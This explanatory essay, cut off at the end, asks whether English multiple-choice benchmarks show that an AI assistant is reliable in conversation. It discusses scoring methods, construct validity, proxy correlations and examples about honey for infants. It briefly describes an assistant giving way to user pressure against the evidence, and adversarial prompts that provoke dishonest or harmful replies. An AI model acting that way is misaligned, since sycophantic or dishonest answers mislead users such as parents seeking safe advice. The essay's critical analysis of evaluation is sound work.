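# Can English multiple-choice tests show whether an AI assistant is reliable in conversation?

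## What a multiple-choice test records and what a conversation demands

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People type questions in their own words, read the reply, and respond with a correction, a complaint or another question. Companies, researchers and regulators audit assistants to find out whether they are fit for such open-ended dialogue, but many audits rely on a much narrower tool, the multiple-choice diagnostic. This is a fixed set of questions with listed options, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the keyed option, the one the test's writers marked as correct. The best-known sets are in English. Auditors and critics disagree about how much such a score shows about an assistant's behavior in conversation.

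According to Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Frederick Kelly introduced the multiple-choice test in 1914 as an efficient measure of schoolchildren's reading. Machine grading later brought the format into university admissions and driving-permit exams. It appeals to auditors of language models for much the same reason, because a program can grade thousands of answers without a person reading them. Open questions are harder to grade. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) notes that even human graders find the task difficult and subjective, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) raises the same problem with LLM judges, language models that grade another model's free text. Shared tests also make models easy to compare. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported results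 on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects) for the models they release, according to Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*.

The share of tests that use multiple choice varies by source. Balepur and colleagues found that the format made up 32 per cent of the tasks in HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, 71 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and 79 per cent in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. By contrast, they estimate that only 7.2 per cent of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare anything. These figures describe the suites and users of 2023 and 2024. Multiple choice and free response are more evenly balanced in the research literature. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) from 2018 to 2024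 and found that 40.0 per cent used multiple choice partially and 18.5 per cent exclusively, while 46.4 per cent used free response partially and 17.8 per cent exclusively.

### How a model takes the test

A language model has no answer sheet. The tester pastes the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:" into one block of text, the prompt, often after five solved examples, and the model continues the text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Take an item on a matter that many parents face:

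> From what age may a parent give a child honey for a cough?
> A. From birth
> B. From six months
> C. From twelve months
> D. From five years

The correct answer is C. Mayo Clinic's *Is it true that honey calms coughs better than cough medicine do?* allows honey from age one but not before, because of the risk of infant botulism, a rare but serious form of food poisoning.

Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives the token "C" a probability of 0.22, "B" 0.10, "A" and "D" 0.04 each, the word "The" 0.50, and all other tokens a combined 0.10. Testers commonly turn these probabilities into a mark in one of three ways.

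Testers can compare only the probabilities of the option letters. Here the correct letter, C, has the highest probability of the four, so the model scores a point. To express the result as a confidence, the tester divides C's probability by the sum for all four letters, which gives 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55. For example, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) limits the model to a single token in its experiments and analyses only the probabilities of A to D. A model can score a point this way even if it was not about to write a letter. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which hosts the ranking, describes a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote" but which still got the point because the correct letter ranked highest among the four.

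Alternatively, testers can let the model write a reply and take its first character as the answer. With the probabilities above, a model that always picks the most likely token begins with "The", and its answer is marked wrong because T is not an option. If the reply opens with "At twelve months", a strict first-character rule records the answer as A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes both failures for scoring by first-token probability: the model starts a sentence instead of giving a letter, or it starts with a letter that belongs to the sentence and isn't meant as an answer. Testers still use generated letters for practical reasons. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM gave up token probabilities because many commercial interfaces, including the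 one for Claude 3, did not provide them.

The remaining procedure extracts the letter from a full answer. The model writes "The earliest safe age is twelve months, so C", and a pattern-matching program or a second language model finds the C. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the extractor and gave the tested model no formatting instructions, which comes closer to what a user would see. But the extractor can also make mistakes, and Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers check any extractor for accuracy and bias.

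So the same model, with the same knowledge, was scored right, wrong and right. Such gaps appeared early. In Hugging Face's comparison, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.637 on MMLU when it had to generate the letter and 0.488 when the scorer compared the probabilities of whole options, including their text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring badly misrepresented what the models wrote. Both sets of models are now outdated, but the problem persists. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) shifted accuracy on one benchmark by more than 60 percentage points by changing only the scorer.

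### One question in four forms

The model has to rank four short texts. Knowing the rule is enough to choose correctly, and knowing part of it improves the odds. A model that knows only that babies should not have honey can rule out A and B and then has an even chance between the other two. A model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time by guessing.

When the same question is free-response, the model must recall "twelve months" without seeing it among the options. Balepur and colleagues treat picking an answer and producing one as separate skills, and cite earlier work in which language models did not perform them consistently. The model must also decide how firmly to word its answer, which it doesn't have to do when picking a letter. A good answer states the age limit without hedging but is tentative about the benefit of honey. Mayo Clinic reports that honey seemed to lessen coughs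 in several studies and to work about as well as a common over-the-counter drug, but adds that better studies are needed to confirm this.

The third form is closer to what a tired parent would type, "my little one has been coughing all night, how much honey should I give her?" The parent leaves out the child's age and may not know that it matters. A three-year-old can have half a teaspoon to a teaspoon, but a ten-month-old should have none. The model has to recognize that the right reply depends on the missing age, then either ask for it or give the answer for both cases. It also has to bring up botulism unprompted. The earlier forms required none of this, because the test's writer had already identified the relevant variable and built the question around it. Chang and colleagues observe that real users routinely phrase the same intent differently, leave things out of their first message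 and rely on context in later ones.

In the fourth form, the conversation continues. The assistant asks the child's age, the parent says ten months, and the assistant advises against honey. The parent objects that the jar is pasteurised and that her own mother gave honey to all her babies. Then she asks about stirring a little into porridge while it cooks. The advice should stay the same, because pasteurised honey carries the risk too and cooking does not make it acceptable, according to *Honey—never for babies under age 1*, a notice from INSPQ, Quebec's public-health institute. If she then writes that she mistyped and the girl is fourteen months old, the advice should change. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) calls sticking to a correct answer against wrong suggestions "conviction", and switching when a correct suggestion arrives "flexibility".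 To show both, an assistant must tell new information from pressure. An assistant that gives way to pressure against the evidence is sycophantic, and one that ignores the corrected age is unhelpful too. The difference can be hard to tell, because a parent who revises the age straight after two refusals may be correcting a slip or may just want a different answer. A careful assistant might check.

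A multi-turn exchange also requires the assistant to keep track of what it has already learned. According to *AutoMedic* (2025), a framework for testing clinical chatbots, a well-posed single question leaves out skills such as managing the flow of dialogue, reading implicit cues, staying coherent and adapting to the user's replies. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026) contains 2,437 such conversations between patients and physicians from an online forum, some of them nine turns long.

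*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* tests a model on neurosurgery exam questions with options, without options, and as an interview in which the model questions a simulated patient. These formats differ in several ways at once, so a poor result in the interview does not identify which difference caused it. Researchers can, for example, vary conversation length without changing the answer format. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the Right Episode*, kept the four options and placed 3,000 questions after long, mixed-topic threads, so that the right letter depended on a constraint stated much earlier, such as a rule that new projects must run on a single consumer graphics card.

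### Reliability and score consistency

The reliability that matters to the parent is how dependably the assistant is correct, consistent, safe and candid about its uncertainty in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) breaks this down into measurable questions, including whether a system reaches the same outcome when someone repeats the task, how much a paraphrase changes its performance, and whether it is correct when it is confident. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that these qualities are independent of capability. A highly capable system may still fail in unpredictable ways.

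Test theorists also use "reliability" for a property of scores. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, describes the basic check, which is to give the test twice, a short time apart, and see how much each person's score varies. "Score consistency" is a less confusing name for this.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a hospital gives an assistant fifty four-option questions on infant feeding, all of which state the child's age, and it gets the same 48 right every day for a month. Meanwhile, a hundred parents write to it about coughing children without mentioning an age, and it recommends a teaspoon of honey to all of them. Twelve of those parents have a baby under one, who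 should not be given honey. Running the test again will not expose these twelve errors, because every question on it includes the age.

A language model's repeatability comes partly from the test settings. Testers often set the temperature, which controls random variation in word choice, to zero, so a rerun on the same set-up returns essentially the same answer letters. Chang and colleagues used 0.7 because they considered it more realistic for a chatbot. A stable score at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will give two worried parents the same advice.

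Score consistency is still necessary, and the hospital's test had it. If a different sample of questions or a different grader would reverse the ranking of two assistants, the ranking can't be used to decide which one to deploy.

### What a score is evidence for

The hospital's test lacked construct validity. A construct is the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. It depends on how the score is interpreted, so the same fifty items can be good evidence that a model knows the feeding rules and poor evidence that it advises parents safely. Cook and Hatala (2016) offer a medical parallel in *Validation of educational assessments*. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) gives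 highly repeatable results that are strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often raised in healthy men and the test leads to needless biopsies. It remains useful for following patients after treatment.

Extrapolation is the inference from performance on a test to performance in the situations one cares about. Cook and Hatala list it as one of four inferences between an observed answer and a decision, each of which can fail separately. Using an assistant's answer to the multiple-choice honey question to predict how it will handle the disputed conversation is an extrapolation. It may well be sound, since an assistant that does not know the age limit can hardly defend it, but it needs to be tested. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed compared their benchmark with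 a more realistic setting.

For a careful audit published in May 2026, Karmakar and Chatterjee assembled 15 freely downloadable models with one to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, and based their main analyses on the ten trained to follow instructions. Four of the five English benchmarks covered the sentiment of short texts, inference between sentences, news topics and school science, and the fifth was a ten-option successor to MMLU. They presented each benchmark in five prompt variants, including a paraphrase, a reordering, a version with three solved examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with 500 questions for every combination of model, benchmark and variant. Besides accuracy, they measured how much it varied between wordings and how well the models' confidence matched it. On the hardest benchmark, the models' stated confidence was far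 higher than their accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not test open-ended generation, other languages or interactive use, and they leave open whether the overconfidence would appear in free text. In the same paper, they recommend their measures as a "deployment-readiness profile". That may be fair for a small model that sorts news stories by topic, but applying it to an assistant in conversation assumes an extrapolation that the audit did not test.

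The dispute over such scores is about what happens at each untested step. Removing the options might change how the models rank or just lower all their scores. A model might or might not keep a correct first answer through ten turns of objections. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on lettered questions might also hedge sensibly in conversation, or the two might have little to do with each other. A high average might also hide the few errors that do harm in a particular task, as it did for the twelve babies. And the parent may be writing in Swahili, while a score on English questions is only indirect evidence of how well a model answers in that language.

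## The case for multiple-choice scores as a proxy

People who defend multiple-choice tests usually argue that the scores predict how well a model converses, not that picking a letter resembles a conversation. If models that do better on a large multiple-choice test usually also do better when people talk to them, an auditor can rank assistants with the cheaper test and save conversational testing for special cases. Researchers have tried to check this by collecting both kinds of score for the same models.

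### What the format offers an auditor

Multiple-choice answers are marked against a fixed key, so two auditors who use the same questions, settings and scorer should get almost the same result. Testing another model takes only computing time, whereas human judges must be paid again for each new model. *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of voice assistants, paid participants $2.50 for every ten votes and collected 7,500 votes on six systems, or 500 for each pair. That comes to $1,875, and a seventh system would need another 3,000 votes. Methods such as answer matching, in which a language model checks an open-ended reply against a reference answer, narrow the cost advantage of multiple choice but don't remove it.

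A large test also has a small sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80 per cent correct, that is roughly 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.8 points with 10,000. Few auditors could afford to grade 10,000 conversations. But the margin covers only chance variation in which questions are drawn from the test's pool, and does not measure performance outside that pool.

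Michael Rodriguez's 2003 synthesis, *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, pooled correlations between people's scores on multiple-choice and written-answer questions and corrected them for measurement error. The correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same question wording. It was lower when the questions differed, especially when the written task was an essay. This supports the inference that an assistant that gets the multiple-choice honey question right would also get it right without the lettered options, but gives much less support for the inference that it would respond well to a worried parent who leaves out the child's age.

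Language models may also react to the format differently from people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compares people and models on text-based pattern puzzles, with eight answer options and with none. Nine human participants averaged 43.0 per cent with options and 44.4 per cent without. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0 to 38.5 per cent when it had to write the answer, and Grok 4 Fast fell from 69.0 to 55.5, while GPT-5 rose from 54.0 to 60.5. GPT-5 therefore had the lowest score of these three models with options and the highest without. Part of this reversal may come from the set-up, because the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast but not in GPT-5.

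### Benchmark scores and human preference

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the proxy claim on dialogue. They scored four of Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject separately. Many of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, but others asked the models to write code, solve arithmetic problems or summarise articles. Because the models date from 2023, the study is now useful mainly for its design.

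Paid annotators compared each Llama model with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 multi-turn samples of 3 to 15 turns. Prompts included "How do I make minestrone soup?" and a request to soften a message about a parking space. At least three of the 2,104 annotators rated each comparison on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for Llama to a strong preference for GPT-3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the ratings into 55 scores per model, one for each area, category or subcategory of use, and correlated each with every benchmark.

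Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and preferences were strongly positive. Some of the best predictors were multiple-choice sets, including MMLU's questions on nutrition, human aging and sociology, but other multiple-choice sets, such as OpenBookQA and COPA, predicted preferences poorly. Preferences in two kinds of use, language assistance and open question answering, did not correlate with most benchmarks.

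Models with higher benchmark scores, however, did worse against GPT-3.5 on three human evaluations: safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty. The last two used prompts that try to provoke bad behavior. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into violations, or that safety benchmarks may not be very good. Human preferences are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a safe refusal can still annoy the reader.

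Each of these correlations, positive or negative, rests on only four data points. At the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation across four models has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant. If two sets of normally distributed scores are unrelated, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely with four points, so one pair in ten will show a correlation above 0.8 by chance. Rank correlations have the same problem. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly once in 24 times. Schaeffer and colleagues computed correlations for 8,800 pairs (160 × 55), but these are not independent tests, because they all use the same four models.

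The small sample also explains why Schaeffer and colleagues found only three non-zero dimensions in the table of correlations. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into its underlying dimensions, and read the three as a general ability and two subtler patterns. But a correlation is computed after subtracting the average from each set of scores, so the four remaining numbers must add up to zero, and any three of them determine the fourth. Scores from four models can therefore vary in at most three dimensions, whatever the benchmarks measure. Random numbers for four models would also give three non-zero values.

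Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted human ratings from benchmarks. They fitted a linear formula to three models, applied it to the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The predictions came close to the actual ratings, although the researchers warn against reading much into so small a sample. All four were Llama 2 models, trained by the same company in the same way. The study makes it plausible that benchmark scores and human approval rose together as the Llama 2 models got larger, but it can't show whether the same benchmarks would predict how people rank assistants from different companies.

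*Mind the Gap* cites comparisons over more models, from 2024 or earlier. In these, scores on MMLU and the science test ARC correlated above 0.8 with results from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means that the test and the voters put about four in five randomly chosen pairs of models in the same order, which is good for a test that costs so little.

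### The general factor

A second argument for the proxy relies on correlations between test scores rather than on human votes. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Language models show the same pattern. If one broad capability explains nearly all their results, a multiple-choice science test measures it about as well as any other test, and an auditor can expect it to show up in conversation too.

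To look for such a factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They put the tests on the same scale and calculate how strongly each pair correlates. Then they find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The best weighted sum captured 90 per cent of the variance, or 4.50 of five units, since each standardised benchmark contributes one. In human testing, the best weighted sum typically captures 40 to 60 per cent.

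Krakauer's method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar, but it tries to set aside whatever is peculiar to a single test and model only what the tests share. Haznitrama and colleagues applied factor analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks. They compared the results with those from random data to decide how many factors to keep, and kept only one. It explained 75 per cent of the variance, which is the average of the ten benchmarks' squared loadings. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

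The factor loadings are the best support here for the idea that multiple-choice scores track scores on more open-ended tests. Among the multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, had a loading of 0.94, and MMLU-Pro, the ten-option successor to MMLU, had 0.83. Among the open-ended tests, LiveCodeBench, where models write programs, had 0.93, and τ-Bench, which tests agents that converse with a user while operating software, had 0.82. If the single factor is all that two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so GPQA Diamond and τ-Bench should correlate at about 0.77, which is high for a multiple-choice test and a multi-turn task.

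Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same on a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with software tools. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of these four from their plain average on the other eleven benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, the average accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. However, the eleven included the other three work benchmarks, so that figure does not reflect academic tests alone.

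This is evidence of what test theory calls convergent validity, meaning that measures that should agree do agree. Discriminant validity is harder to establish from the same numbers, because if a test correlates with everything, an auditor cannot tell whether it measures reliability in particular or only general ability.

### Size, release date and models of similar strength

Models can also rank in a similar order across tests because of when and how companies built them. A newer, larger model usually beats an older, smaller one at science, code and conversation. For older leaderboards, Zhu cites a correlation of about 0.6 between the general factor and the number of parameters across 591 models. Kearns has since proposed a structured capability model to separate the effect of size from other effects. Companies now publish few parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead and found that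 it accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

Removing the time trend weakens the shared factor but doesn't eliminate it, so the factor doesn't only reflect when models were made. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected for a model of that date, the leading component fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty range includes no drop. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since later models are often better because of what their makers learned. Krakauer also reports a decline in the leading component among recent models, from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent from September 2024, but the last figure comes from four models, and he treats it as unconfirmed.

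For a buyer, the range of models in the comparison matters more. A hospital choosing an assistant compares a few current products that all score well, not a 2023 model with a current one. The invented scores below show what can happen. "Conversation" is the percentage of test conversations that an assistant handled correctly.

| Assistant | Multiple choice | Conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 28 |
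| B | 45 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 57 |
| D | 75 | 69 |
| E | 88 | 82 |
| F | 89 | 78 |
| G | 90 | 81 |
| H | 91 | 77 |

The two columns correlate at 0.99 across all eight assistants, but at −0.65 across E to H, the four a hospital would consider. A hospital that picks the highest multiple-choice score gets H, the worst of the four in conversation. With other invented numbers, the correlation among these four could have been strongly positive, and the overall correlation would still have been near 0.99. The overall correlation is high because of the gap between weak and strong assistants, so the hospital can't use it to choose among the top four. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range.

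Multiple-choice scores become a worse proxy as tests age. Once the leading models all score above 90 per cent, their scores vary too little to predict much, and Krakauer estimates that MMLU levels off at about 94 per cent. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window, which removes the time trend but also makes it harder to show that multiple-choice scores are a good proxy.

### Reweighting the questions

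Defenders of benchmarks can respond to weak correlations by keeping the questions and changing how much each one counts. An ordinary score gives every question the same weight. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) instead learned the weights from rankings of models by helpfulness or honesty. Their data covered 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They used one benchmark, IFEval, to rank the models and reweighted the questions in the other five, which were mostly multiple-choice.

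The method compares two models at a time, scoring each by multiplying its mark on every question by that question's weight and adding up the results. If the preferred model has the lower score, the program adjusts the weights to close the gap. Over time, this raises the weight of questions that helpful models tend to get right and lowers the weight of questions that don't separate helpful from unhelpful models. After training on many pairs, Gutierrez and colleagues tested the weights on models that hadn't been used to set them.

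In one test, researchers trained on models below 70 billion parameters and ranked the larger ones. The plain average of the benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.15 with helpfulness. Picking the best of 52 tasks raised it to 0.49, and reweighting raised it to 0.71. For honesty, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.71. So the answers to standard questions contained much more information about these preferences than the usual score did.

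Gutierrez and colleagues simulated preferences about these models, though, instead of collecting them from people. They used reward models, which are programs trained to score replies as a human or AI judge would. The choice of reward model mattered a good deal. With a different one for helpfulness, the correlation after reweighting was 0.33. The rankings also came from replies to IFEval's instruction-following prompts, so they do not show how a model handles a long disagreement with a user.

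Learning the weights also requires a trustworthy ranking of many models on the quality of interest, and an auditor who already has one may not need the benchmark. Naive reweighting took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty well-chosen models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues identified the right twenty only with hindsight. The method would help most where someone has already paid for a large human evaluation and wants to extend it to new models at low cost. Even then, the auditor would have to use the reweighted score to predict preference, because the plain percentage that most audits report did badly in the same experiment.

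### A proxy that failed for voice assistants

The text results do not guarantee that a fixed test will predict preference elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* examined assistants that listen to speech and answer in text. Its 484 participants spoke to pairs of anonymous systems and chose the better reply. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with scores on 20 speech datasets, which tested skills such as recognizing emotion, accent and sarcasm, transcribing speech and answering spoken questions.

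The study used Kendall's tau to compare each dataset's ranking of the systems with users' ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. No dataset scored above 0.33. Six systems form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.33 means that the two rankings matched on ten pairs and differed on five. A statistical model that combined several benchmarks explained 30 per cent of the variation in preferences. Two datasets had a significant positive correlation with preferences, but one of them tested whether systems could guess the speaker's age, and every system did worse than chance on it.

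The mismatch between test scores and user preferences probably arose because most participants asked for information or advice that a transcript would convey just as well, while many of the datasets tested what gets lost in a transcript. Users' favorite system was a simple one that fed the output of a speech-to-text program into a small Llama 3 text model. GPT-4o led on more of the static tests than any other system but did not come first with users.

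This result is serious evidence against a general rule that fixed tests predict preference, but weaker evidence against multiple-choice tests of text. With six systems, a tau has to reach about 0.87 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The researchers also chose the six for their strong benchmark results and left out weaker systems, which restricts the range, as in the invented table. Participants judged single exchanges, so the study provides no evidence about multi-turn reliability. The most useful lesson for an auditor is that a test's predictive value depends on whether its questions require the skills that users draw on.

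### Safety and hedging

The proxy view is easiest to defend as a claim about general quality among models of clearly different strength. A low score on relevant questions is a good reason to reject an assistant, and a large gap between two assistants' scores is decent evidence of which one users would prefer. A gap of one or two points between current products is weak evidence of users' preferences, even when the test has enough questions to measure the gap precisely.

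The view doesn't extend to safety. In Schaeffer and colleagues, human safety ratings were negatively correlated with benchmark scores. Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result doesn't support a positive one. The general-factor studies don't supply the missing evidence, since the ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues cover knowledge, reasoning, code, instruction following and tool use, but not safety. A safety claim needs evidence from the task itself, such as a trial in which members of the public seek medical advice from an assistant.

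There is even less support for using test scores to judge hedging, because none of these studies compared the scores with how well assistants word their uncertainty. One of Zhu's twelve benchmarks deducts marks for hallucinated (invented) answers, and it correlated positively with all the others. That is a hopeful sign about candor, but it doesn't show whether an assistant says "I'm not sure" at the right moments. Preference votes are a poor substitute for a direct measure of hedging. *Mind the Gap* examined 100 of the reasons that users gave for their choices, and found that 31 per cent mentioned the level of detail and 11 per cent accuracy. A detailed, confident reply on how much honey to give a ten-month-old might well win such a vote, although babies that young should have none.

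## The case against generalising from multiple-choice scores

Critics argue that no one has justified the steps from a multiple-choice score to a claim about conversation. They would object, for example, to an audit report that concluded a model was a reliable assistant because it scored 88 per cent. Most of them do accept that the score measures something and that strong models tend to do well on many tests at once.

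Educational testing has a standard way to examine inferences from test scores. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks testers to state every inference between a test-taker's answers and the use of the score, then judge how plausible each one is. The usual inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

### The steps from 88 per cent to "reliable"

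Suppose the model answered 440 of 500 four-option questions on child health correctly. Multiple choice works well for scoring, the step that turns the model's output into a mark, because each answer can be checked against a key. Keys can be wrong, and Balepur and colleagues also list questions with several correct options and questions that lack necessary context. But an auditor can find and fix these faults while keeping the multiple-choice format.

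Multiple-choice tests are also a strong basis for generalising from these 500 questions to others of the same kind. The margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the model would probably score between 85 and 91 per cent on the whole pool. That holds only if the 500 are a fair sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students sit without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

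Extrapolation is the step of inferring how an assistant will perform in real conversations from its answers to lettered questions. Multiple-choice tests don't justify this step, however many questions the auditor asks. Cook and Hatala name an authentic test setting as one kind of evidence for it. A comparison between test scores and performance in use would be another.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, analyse a case in which extrapolation failed. In a medical study, a language model working alone named the right condition 95 per cent of the time, but people who consulted the model did so only 34 per cent of the time. Raman and colleagues attribute 12 of the 61 lost percentage points to the wording of the queries, since doctors had written the test cases and users wrote their own queries. They attribute another 19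 to the move from a single message to a conversation, and the other 30 to people having to draw their own conclusions from what the model told them.

The model in that study had to produce a diagnosis without answer options, so removing the options from a test would not by itself close such a gap. The assistant's unreliability does not account for all 61 points, because people sometimes ignore good advice. But the assistant is partly responsible if it lists the likely diagnosis among five unlikely ones and the user misses it.

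The decision step goes from expected performance to an action, such as putting the assistant on a hospital's website. Even if the assistant would answer 88 per cent of parents correctly, the hospital would need to know what wrong answers the other 12 per cent would get, and what those parents would have done without the assistant.

Test theorists disagree about whether this last step is part of validity. Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity* that the American testing standards define validity as support for interpreting scores in view of their proposed uses. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that this definition combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it in a certain way. On either view, knowing what the 88 per cent means is not enough to decide whether to deploy the assistant.

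### What a test leaves out and what it adds

A score can mislead because the test omits part of the quality it is meant to measure or because it also measures something else. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls the first threat construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance.

For an example of underrepresentation, take a father who writes that his son has come out in a rash after trying a new food. A multiple-choice question can test whether the assistant knows the usual causes, but not whether it admits that it can't judge a rash it hasn't seen, or whether it switches from home remedies to emergency advice when the father mentions three messages later that the boy's lips are swelling.

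Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick describes pupils who know a subject but lose marks because the questions are hard to read. Similarly, a model might explain the rash well to the father but lose marks because it doesn't reply with the single letter the test requires. Scores are too high when the format contains clues. In the honey question, a model might favour six or twelve months because test writers often put the right answer between two extremes, a clue that a parent's message wouldn't contain. Scores also rise when a model has already seen the questions, just as a musician does better in a sight-reading test if they already know the piece. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had seen 45 per cent of the test questions in one reading benchmark.

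Both threats apply to conversational tests too. Messick warned about them particularly in "authentic" simulations, where the context supplies its own clues. A simulated parent may make the honey conversation too easy by volunteering the child's age, and an LLM judge may give longer replies higher scores. So flaws in multiple-choice tests do not show that a conversational test would measure reliability better.

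Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test also depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet part of a broader mathematical competence. Similarly, the ability to follow a strict format is irrelevant to a test of medical knowledge, but an assistant that fills in hospital forms needs it.

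### How often benchmark makers support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers deal with these problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts manually reviewed, keeping 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims.

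Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key, was the most common scoring method. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3 per cent used it at least in part and 40.7 per cent used nothing else. Only 40.0 per cent used any multiple choice, so many free-response tests must also have relied on exact matching. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language.

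Authors offered some evidence of construct validity in 53.4 per cent of the papers. The reviewers counted generously, including authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Authors used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results in only 16.0 per cent of the papers. Most therefore skipped this check on generalisation, even though a fixed answer key makes it easy.

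The review is better evidence about research habits than about any particular score. Reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bean and colleagues also recorded what authors reported, not whether the scores predicted anything, so a benchmark whose makers never discussed validity may still predict well.

### Do tests of the same quality agree?

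Auditors can look for validity evidence that a benchmark's paper lacks by running many benchmarks on the same models. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and correlating all the results. An auditor might test forty assistants on knowledge of feeding rules and on refusal of dangerous requests, each once by multiple choice and once in free text. If the assistants rank similarly on the two refusal tests despite the different formats, those tests have convergent validity. If their ranking on the multiple-choice refusal test instead resembles their ranking on the multiple-choice knowledge test, the refusal test lacks discriminant validity and probably measures general ability, or skill at multiple choice, more than refusal.

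In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks under four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models scored too similarly and four with formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

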